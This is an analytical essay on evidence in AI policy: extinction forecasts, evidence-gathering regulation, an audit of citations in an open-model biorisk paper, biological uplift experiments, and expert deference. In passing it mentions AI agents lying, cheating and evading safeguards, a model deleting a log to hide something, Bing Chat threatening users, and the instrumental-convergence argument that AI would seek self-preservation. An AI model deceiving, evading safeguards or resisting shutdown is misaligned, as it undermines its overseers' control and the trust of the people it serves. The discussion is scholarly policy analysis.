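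Philosophers, following Carl Hempel, call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. An adviser who tells a legislator that AI could cause extinction risks supporting expensive rules against a danger that doesn't exist, while one who says the danger is unproven risks leaving people exposed to a real one. As with the 5% significance threshold in statistics, a stricter standard of proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, though better evidence can reduce both.

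Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, tried to keep values out of the scientist's job by having scientists report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine for live virus, and a doctor wants to give the vaccine to children while a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Evidence good enough for the vet may not be good enough for the doctor, so the laboratory can't accept or reject the vaccine in a way that suits both. Jeffrey thought it should report a probability and let each of them decide. Forecasters who publish a probability of extinction and leave the policy to governments are following his advice.

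Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 3%, a scientist must already have accepted that the evidence supports 3%, which requires another judgement about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey called this one of the weightiest difficulties for his own view. It matters a great deal for extinction, and less for the vaccine, where the figure comes from counting contaminated samples by a procedure that everyone accepts. Extinction forecasters have no agreed procedure, and one who writes "3%" instead of "somewhere between 0.01% and 10%" has made a choice that the reader can't see.

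Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, adds that scientists make such choices before they reach a conclusion. They choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results, and can be wrong at each step. Her examples are laboratory studies of whether dioxins, which are widespread pollutants, cause cancer in animals. Some animals that receive no dioxin also get cancer, so researchers must decide how much more cancer in the dosed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter threshold protects manufacturers from false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss a danger to the public. Someone who reads only the published conclusion can't undo that choice, so Douglas rejects the suggestion that scientists should leave it to whoever uses their work to weigh the consequences of errors. She also argues that because people treat scientists' statements as authoritative,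 scientists have some responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong.

Testers of AI models face similar choices. If a model deletes a log file during a test, the tester has to classify the deletion as an attempt to hide something or as a mistake. Whether testers count doubtful cases as attempts to hide something depends on whether they are more afraid of missing a dangerous model or of causing needless alarm. An adviser comparing two reports should ask how each tester classified the doubtful cases before treating a difference in the results as a disagreement about the model.

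### Where the threshold falls

The expected-cost test from the first section shows whether an adviser needs to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Take an invented measure that costs 1 unit and would halve a loss of 100. If the loss has probability *p*, the measure saves 50 × *p* on average, so it is worth its cost when

50 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 2%.

At the median estimate of 3%, the expected saving is 1.5 and the government should adopt the measure, but at the median of 0.38% the saving is 0.19 and it should not. If the measure costs only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.2%, below both medians, and the adviser can recommend the measure without settling the dispute. Even AI experts at the 25th percentile, with an estimate of 0.25%, would narrowly agree, though many superforecasters still would not.

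Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a stricter test, under which governments would adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A measure costing 0.1 that only reduces the chance of extinction fails this test, although the median superforecaster's estimate would justify it. This is like refusing to buy insurance unless it comes with some other benefit. The test makes sense for someone who thinks that all the estimates could be far too high, but that person is relying on a low estimate of the risk, even if they don't state it.

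The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which could make the loss a million times larger. In the example, raising the loss from 100 to 100 million would lower the threshold for the measure costing 1 from 2% to one in 50 million, so almost any estimate would justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They fear that such reasoning would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Better forecasting cannot settle whether to count people who may never exist, because that is a question of value.

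A government can't avoid these problems by refusing to use probabilities. The minimax rule, which Jeffrey discusses, needs no probabilities and chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 100 without the measure and 50 plus the measure's cost with it, so minimax would recommend paying anything up to 50, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey considered it too pessimistic as a general rule. Doing nothing until someone produces a reliable probability goes to the other extreme and treats the risk as zero in the meantime. Jeffrey also warned that the lack of a justifiable number doesn't imply that the reasonable degree of belief is zero.

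The example also assumes that everyone knows the measure would halve the loss. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why extinction forecasts are little help in estimating a measure's effect. If astronomers could certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but that would be no reason to dismantle the deflection programme. An adviser needs to know the probability with the measure and without it. Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 mix the two, because they already include each forecaster's guess about what governments will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, three worried participants lowered their estimates partly because governments had begun to pay attention, so the lower figures give legislators no reason to stop paying attention.

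### The case for stating numbers anyway

Defenders of extinction forecasts can accept most of this and still prefer numbers to words. Everybody who argues about AI policy makes claims about the future, and "extremely unlikely" could mean 2% to one person and one in a million to another. In the example above, those figures would lead to different decisions even about the cheap measure. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think experts translate vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. Both things happen, and the remedy seems to be giving policymakers the threshold along with the estimate, so that they can compare the two instead of treating "3%" as large or small in itself.

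Numerical estimates also make it possible to look for cruxes, as the adversarial collaboration did. For instance, a sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million might say they would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, others could hold the sceptic to the new estimate.

Forecasts can be useful on subjects with few precedents, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed. On 15 December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while some news organisations were still predicting peace. Unlike forecasters of AI extinction, however, these users could consider a troop build-up visible to satellites, and their question would resolve within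 about a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs or its performance at realistic tasks, if the question is meaningful. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think that definition is too weak to matter for policy. An adviser who quoted the 96% without checking the definition would mislead legislators even if the forecast came true.

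### Regulating for evidence first

A government that waits for better numbers instead of acting on speculative ones still faces the evidence dilemma that Ziosi and her co-authors describe. The next paper quotes Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of scientific disputes, which describes researchers who studied the ozone layer as "wanting to prevent damage, but not being able to prove that damage was coming". Those researchers predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction prompted people to look for it.

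In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose about their models. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A record without disasters can be misleading too, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

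They also show that calls for more evidence have often served industries facing regulation. They quote a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about an AI bill, and invite readers to guess which quotation is about AI. They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, for not disclosing that five of them had industry affiliations. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, as Goldman recommends when a novice can't judge the arguments, but they don't show that the request is wrong. A company that asks for proof because it wants delay may still be right that the proof is missing.

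Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 aims for process regulation, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. When they surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven allowed courts to compare a developer's safety documents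 with those of its competitors.

The threshold example shows when this approach is worthwhile. Suppose an adviser thinks estimates of 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be right. The average is 1.69%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the government should not buy the measure that costs 1. Suppose also that a reporting rule would reveal in time which estimate was right. Half the time, the government would learn that the answer was 3%, adopt the measure and gain 0.5 on average, so the rule is worth up to 0.25. If the rule has a one-in-five chance of revealing the answer in time, it is worth up to 0.05.

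The chance of a clear answer may be smaller still. Even one of the best cruxes from the adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A government could learn a good deal about cyberattacks and fraud from incident reports, but perhaps very little about extinction. The reports would still be useful, but an adviser shouldn't promise that they will resolve the larger dispute.

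Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their rules would burden developers by noting that the large companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. If reporting rules lead to stricter ones, they argue, it will be because the information persuaded somebody. That is mostly right, but it overlooks the possibility that officials will misread the information or that a new agency will look for more to regulate. Still, the rules require little compared with a ban, and many would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test because they would help with ordinary harms even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor have since endorsed transparency and independent audits in a joint statement with the "AI 2027" team. On these measures, at least, the dispute over extinction probabilities affects policy less than its tone suggests.

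### Whether science can keep up

Ajeya Cotra is very worried about extinction but still thinks governments should demand scientific evidence, as she argues in a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence. She compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it is informative. Such rules make both slower than an ideal reasoner, but they let people with different starting assumptions agree on at least some facts. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk, yet has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her concerns do. She expects that relaxing governments' standards of evidence would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful rules for AI.

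She fears that science will be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by her reckoning a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. AI research can go out of date within months. The METR experiment in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down used tools from early 2025. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Even a careful adviser who cited the first experiment in 2026 would have been citing a sound result about tools that people had stopped using.

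Cotra still thinks that researchers may agree in time on enough to support serious technical standards. They no longer have to speculate about whether people will build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and they have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. She doesn't expect the evidence ever to be as strong as the evidence on tobacco or climate change. Agreement is plausible on claims that researchers can test on existing systems, such as how often an agent evades a particular safeguard. It is less plausible on the probability of extinction, because the systems that worry her most don't exist yet, and people who agree about every experiment so far could still estimate that probability at 0.38% or 3%.

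## Open models and biological weapons: policy papers checked against their sources

Researchers can study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon more easily than whether it will cause human extinction, because they can watch people attempt related tasks with and without a language model. In 2023 several policy papers warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, though hardly any evidence from such experiments existed. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) checked one paper's citations against their sources and found much less support than the citations suggested. Researchers have since run better experiments, and the largest found a smaller effect than its designers had planned for.

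### The claim about open models

The paper 1a3orn chose, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and several universities and think tanks. It is about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Seger and colleagues argue that users could remove an open model's safeguards or train it further to add dangerous abilities, and that the developer could never withdraw it after release.

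They thought that some models "likely to be developed in the near future" might be too dangerous to release in this way, at least at first. One danger they listed was that such models could help non-experts obtain known biological weapons, or help to create new ones. They wrote that existing models had arguably not reached the critical level. They wanted developers to assess the risks before publishing weights and to consider alternatives, such as giving access only to researchers and auditors. When the stakes were high enough, governments would enforce safety measures through licences, fines or liability law.

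The paper has more than 20 authors, with affiliations ranging from a law school to a medical statistics unit. According to a note, not all of them endorse every claim, so the long author list is weak evidence that many people checked the sentences about biology.

### Where the citations led

For each biology citation, 1a3orn asked whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook, and whether a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. With nuclear weapons, for example, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

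The second question is harder than 1a3orn makes it look. They argue that if missing knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a language model can remove only 0.1% of it. That works for time and money, which add up over a project. Probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(learns enough) × P(carries it out, having learned enough).

Suppose someone has a 50% chance of learning enough and a 0.1% chance of then carrying it out (both figures are invented). The chance of success is 0.05%, and a perfect tutor would double it to 0.1%, even though nearly all of the difficulty is practical. Whether this doubling matters depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

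Some of the citations were only background, and others were to material from AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but the only relevant passage 1a3orn could find was about compounds publicly available online. They also cited Anthropic, which had asked biosecurity experts to spend more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. Anthropic reported that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing, and that serious risks might arrive in two or three years. It published no data from the exercise and declined to comment further for a November 2023 Semafor article, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. 1a3orn counted Anthropic's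 report as some evidence, and the best in the set, but thought it was impossible for an outsider to assess.

Only one of the cited works was an experiment on the question. Students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named suitable viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

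Other works on the list relied on the same experiment, including an essay on AI and biological misuse. Its author called it an open question whether language models teach such subjects better than search engines do. Seger and colleagues cited the essay for their claim that future models could help non-experts. The essay does raise that possibility, so the citation isn't false, but most readers would expect a cited source to do more. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who repeat one another, three citations that go back to one experiment provide little more evidence than the experiment itself.

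1a3orn then looked at a newer study, partly by the same researchers, in case the first was unusually weak. People with some training in biology questioned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, after the researchers had removed its safeguards. The participants found some but not all of the information needed to obtain a historic pandemic virus. The researchers had found all of it online and in scientific papers. Like the first study, this one had no group that used only a search engine.

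Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, had funded many of the organisations involved, including at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn wondered whether it had made an honest oversight or had paid for footnotes to support a conclusion it already held. Commenters replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where an opposing paper's author worked. That paper argued that developing a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than getting the basic knowledge. One commenter, who worked for an organisation Open Philanthropy funded, could recall only one project that the funder had asked for. The funding is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that anybody distorted a result.

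### Concessions on both sides

A co-author of the Llama 2 study replied to *Propaganda or Science* that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it. The co-author agreed that the study did not establish that existing open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a good language model is a cheap tutor that can explain complex concepts and experimental design. The co-author asked sceptics whether they would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

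That is a good argument for expecting some effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. 1a3orn expected models to speed up laboratory work in general, much as spreadsheets did, which would help honest laboratories as well as dangerous ones.

1a3orn had also overstated what the policy paper recommends. They described it as an argument for banning powerful open models, but Seger and colleagues write in a footnote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky". 1a3orn accepted that they should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. They added that Seger and colleagues make factual claims about models that may be a long way off while asking for policies that would start soon.

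1a3orn's own sourcing had a similar weakness. They had justified their choice of paper by saying that many people in AI policy had praised it, but the four people they linked to were all co-authors. One of the four replied that the linked comments had not called the paper good and thoughtful, but thought the criticism of its biology sources was valid.

A commenter from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Llama 2 study, pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, a problem that checking citations can't solve. The commenter admitted that this makes the subject difficult, because someone who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the reasoning they can show, and should pay trusted opponents to examine it. An adviser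 who can't see the evidence can still ask whether any informed sceptic has seen it.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general method for making the missing comparison. Its six-step framework assesses marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. The paper uses the framework to score seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse. The table shows the scores for the Llama 2 study.

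| Step | What a study should cover | Llama 2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear |
| Existing risk | How serious the danger is without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | What already protects people, and how well | Partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Absent |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could cope | Absent |
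| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, the exception being the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The policy paper by Seger and colleagues was among the seven for its discussion of cyberattacks, which gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident and did not compare them with closed models or web search. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it isn't enough by itself to show that open models increase the risk.

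The framework doesn't always favour open models. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop.

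Several of the co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that release or host open models. Goldman would tell a novice to note such interests. But two other co-authors had given Seger and colleagues feedback on their paper, so the two camps had some contact. A reader can also apply the six steps without trusting the people who wrote them.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, such as older technology or closed models. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor would find a small marginal risk every time, but after ten releases the chance of success would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their framework does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

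### Experiments with a comparison group

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported a comparison they ran at RAND, a US research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

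The plans averaged 3.52 without a language model and 3.30 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The published statistics imply that the true effect of a language model was probably between 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. A large benefit to planners is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what those models could help with, which is a strong conclusion to draw from twelve plans. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought policymakers should treat this study and another like it as a basis for further research, not as conclusive.

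A team's members seemed to matter more than its tools. An extra team, skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, produced the best plan. After reading the team's logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed its high biology score to diligent reading of academic papers, and found that the team had not relied on the model for its central tactics.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work rather than written plans in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous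 requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to show much about whether the models helped, and two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with language models and 18.8% without. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters predicted 27% and 12%, so it also overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help them. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

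Other results favoured the group with language models, which did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. Those with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models did better on 21.

To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It also isn't safe to multiply 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence, since the same statistical model's estimate for completing all three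 core tasks was only 1.32.

### Older models and newer claims

A null result from 2025 applies to the models of 2025 and the people who used them. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models or more skilled users might produce a larger effect, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. For the same reasons, the trial can't confirm or refute a company's safety classification of a model released in 2026.

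The trial is a partial check on Anthropic's 2023 prediction because it took place near the start of the period in which Anthropic thought serious risks might arrive. For complete novices, the start of that period now looks too early. But the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A commenter on 1a3orn's post who had studied molecular biology was more worried about people who already have the training and equipment, and the trial did not test them.

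Opinion at RAND has moved too. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that many safety assessments rely too heavily on the barrier of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The trial by Hong and colleagues, published two months later, supports them in one respect, since more than half of the group without language models managed cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks.

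An adviser who wrote in 2026 that RAND had found no added risk would be citing a real result about models from 2023 but leaving out later arguments by other RAND authors.

The people behind the 2023 paper have also moved on to new questions. The Centre for the Governance of AI later published Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, on how to use tests of a model's abilities to assess risk, and Righetti became one of the 2026 trial's two senior authors. Richard Moulange, a co-author of the 2023 paper, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to ask AI agents biological questions and the agents to run specialised biology software for them. Neither experiment tested such a system.

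### What a non-specialist can check

Most of what 1a3orn did takes more patience than knowledge of biology. A non-specialist can open each source and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. They can also check whether a study had a comparison group, which models the researchers tested, whether the same people or institution have published anything since, and whether several citations trace back to the same experiment.

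Simple arithmetic reveals some errors. Mouton and colleagues, for instance, count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks and give the share as 0.0001%. The correct share is about 0.017%, roughly 170 times as high. The error doesn't affect their experiment, but it could mislead anyone who quoted the percentage as a base rate.

These checks take a long time. 1a3orn wrote thousands of words about the citations on one topic in one paper and didn't attempt the rest. The checks also show only how well a claim is supported, not whether it is true. If Anthropic's unpublished data were sound, the warning about future models could be right even though its public sources were poor. Nor can checking citations settle whether a government should act before better evidence appears.

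A comparison group can also give false reassurance. The RAND study and the laboratory trial each had one, but both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect, and a reader without some knowledge of statistics might not realise this. Judging how closely the trial's tasks resembled the real work takes laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the remaining tasks. The trial understates the risk if language models help most with the parts left out, but overstates it if those parts would stop almost everyone anyway. An adviser would have to ask someone who has run such a laboratory which is more likely.

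## Who is qualified: the complaint of too much deference to technologists

Judging the experiments on AI and biological weapons took laboratory experience, but for many other questions about AI, it is less obvious whose experience counts. Some critics say governments listen too much to people who build AI but who know little about its effects on society. Others say people who have never built an AI system can't judge its risks.

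### A task force of technical experts

Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, makes the first complaint, that AI policy defers too much to technologists. He is a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He begins with two Senate hearings in May 2023. At one, senators asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two other witnesses how to oversee AI. At the other, most proposals were about bringing more technologists into federal agencies. He also counts 22 of the 26 members of a White House advisory committee on AI as technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

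These examples use the word "technologist" loosely. Mittelsteadt calls the witnesses at the oversight hearing a trio of computer scientists, but one of them, Gary Marcus, trained as a psychologist, and another, Christina Montgomery of IBM, is a lawyer. An executive may be no better than a senator at reading a test log. Some of what Mittelsteadt describes may therefore be deference to companies rather than to technical skill.

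Mittelsteadt's main case is a task force that Congress set up to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students shared computers, data and training. Congress required the 12 members to be technical experts in AI or related fields. Mittelsteadt argues that the underlying question was the economic one of whether computing costs keep people outside the big technology companies from innovating in AI. He says the engineers designed a product instead of studying that question, and that only two paragraphs of their 104-page report establish what the problem is. He adds that, according to market research, computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier.

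*Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's report, roughly supports his count. One paragraph of the introduction says that investment in AI research and education has been unequal. Another says that computing power and data have become concentrated in large companies, well-funded universities and national laboratories. As evidence of economic harm, the report notes that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. An economist would have asked why the number fell. Expensive computing is one possible reason, but investors may also have preferred companies that already had products. This diagnosis is thin support for the $2.6 billion the task force wanted over six years.

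However, the members' training is only part of the explanation. Congress listed nine things the plan had to cover, including ownership, security, privacy and funding, but not a study of market barriers. A panel of economists with the same list would also have written mostly about design. Congress did ask whether the resource was advisable, which left room for the economic question. The task force also included an economist, Julia Lane of New York University, so the rule about technical experts did not exclude economics altogether.

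Mittelsteadt's point about market barriers also only partly applies, because the NAIRR Task Force intended the resource mainly for researchers, teachers and students. Start-ups would qualify only if they had won certain federal grants. A start-up that can raise money to rent computers is in a different position from a student at a small college, so research on companies is weak evidence about the student. Mittelsteadt says his criticism doesn't make the resource a bad idea. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024.

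### Arguments from credentials

Mittelsteadt quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that AI experts are not the real experts on AI's broader implications. A forum post, *Against Conflating Expertise*, makes the same argument by comparing AI experts to a master printing-press mechanic in Gutenberg's time, who would not have been the best person to predict the effects of printing. The post favors the historian Yuval Noah Harari over the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a source on such questions.

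One reader asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had predicted better than the inventors. The author named the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the novelist Wilkie Collins with the idea that the threat of mutual destruction could keep the peace. One novelist's correct guess is weak evidence, because nobody has counted the novelists who guessed wrong. The printing-press analogy doesn't give a reason to trust the historian's predictions either, although it does give a reason to doubt the mechanic's.

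The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about safety in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which lists "wrong experts" among the types of people who doubt that AI is dangerous. These are established researchers in fields such as computer vision who comment on AI safety without having studied it. This is Collins and Evans's point about scientists who speak outside their specialism. It is fair, but Yampolskiy applies it only to sceptics. Geoffrey Hinton, who supports safety measures, also made his name by developing AI, so a standard that disqualifies LeCun from dismissing the danger would also disqualify Hinton from warning of it.

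The opposite argument is that safety researchers who don't write code can't judge AI risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report and reject this claim in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a later survey of sceptics' arguments. They also quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safeguards for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His objection applies to programmers too, since they have not seen human-level AI either. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have already published a great deal and that AI is already in use. The second reply is better, because the number of publications doesn't show that the researchers are right, whereas they can now test some safeguards on existing systems.

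One way to test these arguments is to split a prediction into parts and ask which training helps with each. Suppose an adviser wants to know what share of call-centre jobs a new model will replace within three years. A simple estimate is

share of jobs lost = share of the work the model can do × share of that work employers hand over to it.

The table shows how the range of possible answers narrows as the adviser consults different people. All the figures are invented.

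| Whom the adviser consults | Work the model can do | Share of it handed over | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20–80% | 5–60% | 1–48% |
| Someone who tests AI models | 45–55% | 5–60% | 2–33% |
| A labour economist | 20–80% | 25–35% | 5–28% |
| Both | 45–55% | 25–35% | 11–19% |

Cowen is right that consulting only the tester leaves a very wide range, but so does consulting only the economist. The economist helps more in this example because the adviser started out knowing less about employers than about the model. The tester could easily help more if nobody outside the company had tested the model.

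Claims about losing control of AI also have parts that call for different skills. Finding out whether a trained model pursues goals that its operator didn't intend takes experiments that require technical skill to design. Whether the operator could disconnect the model depends partly on computer security and on how well the organisation is run. But some of the reasoning is about goals in general, and a careful person who has never written code can follow it.

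### A survey of what AI experts have read

The best-known example of such reasoning is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. One such subgoal is staying switched on, since a system designed to cure a disease can't do so once someone has turned it off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

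Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those he contacted had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. As Field acknowledges, people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. If so, the unfamiliarity could be even more common than he found.

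According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. If 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% must have known at least a little about it. An adviser who quoted the abstract would understate how much the experts knew.

An expert can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Forty-three percent had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, although many of them probably used it every day.

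Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

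A small group of safety researchers could also produce the whole correlation. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents. His percentages for the different professions fit 86 answers rather than 111, which would make the group eight people. If familiarity and opinion are unrelated among everyone else, and unrelated within the group, the size of the correlation is

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*,

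where *p* is the group's share of the sample, and *a* and *b* are the gaps between its average and everyone else's on opinion and familiarity, in standard deviations. The published averages put *a* at about 1.45. If *b* is 1.9, which is a guess but a plausible one for people who study the subject, the result is 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.45 × 1.9, or about 0.23. In that case the correlation would say nothing about whether academics or engineers are sceptical because they haven't read enough. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would help to settle this.

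The survey also included an experiment that tested cause more directly. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings (three warnings about AI or other technology and an ordinary news article) and compared their opinions before and after. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test. The adversarial collaboration described earlier was a much stronger one, and its sceptics hardly changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours. Reading more of the literature may still change some sceptics' minds, but it seems unlikely to resolve most of the disagreement.

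Field's results also give some support to the complaint about people who don't build AI. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the other experts. This gap matters much more for claims about how training works than for arguments about what an agent with a given goal would do.

### Where 272 experts disagreed

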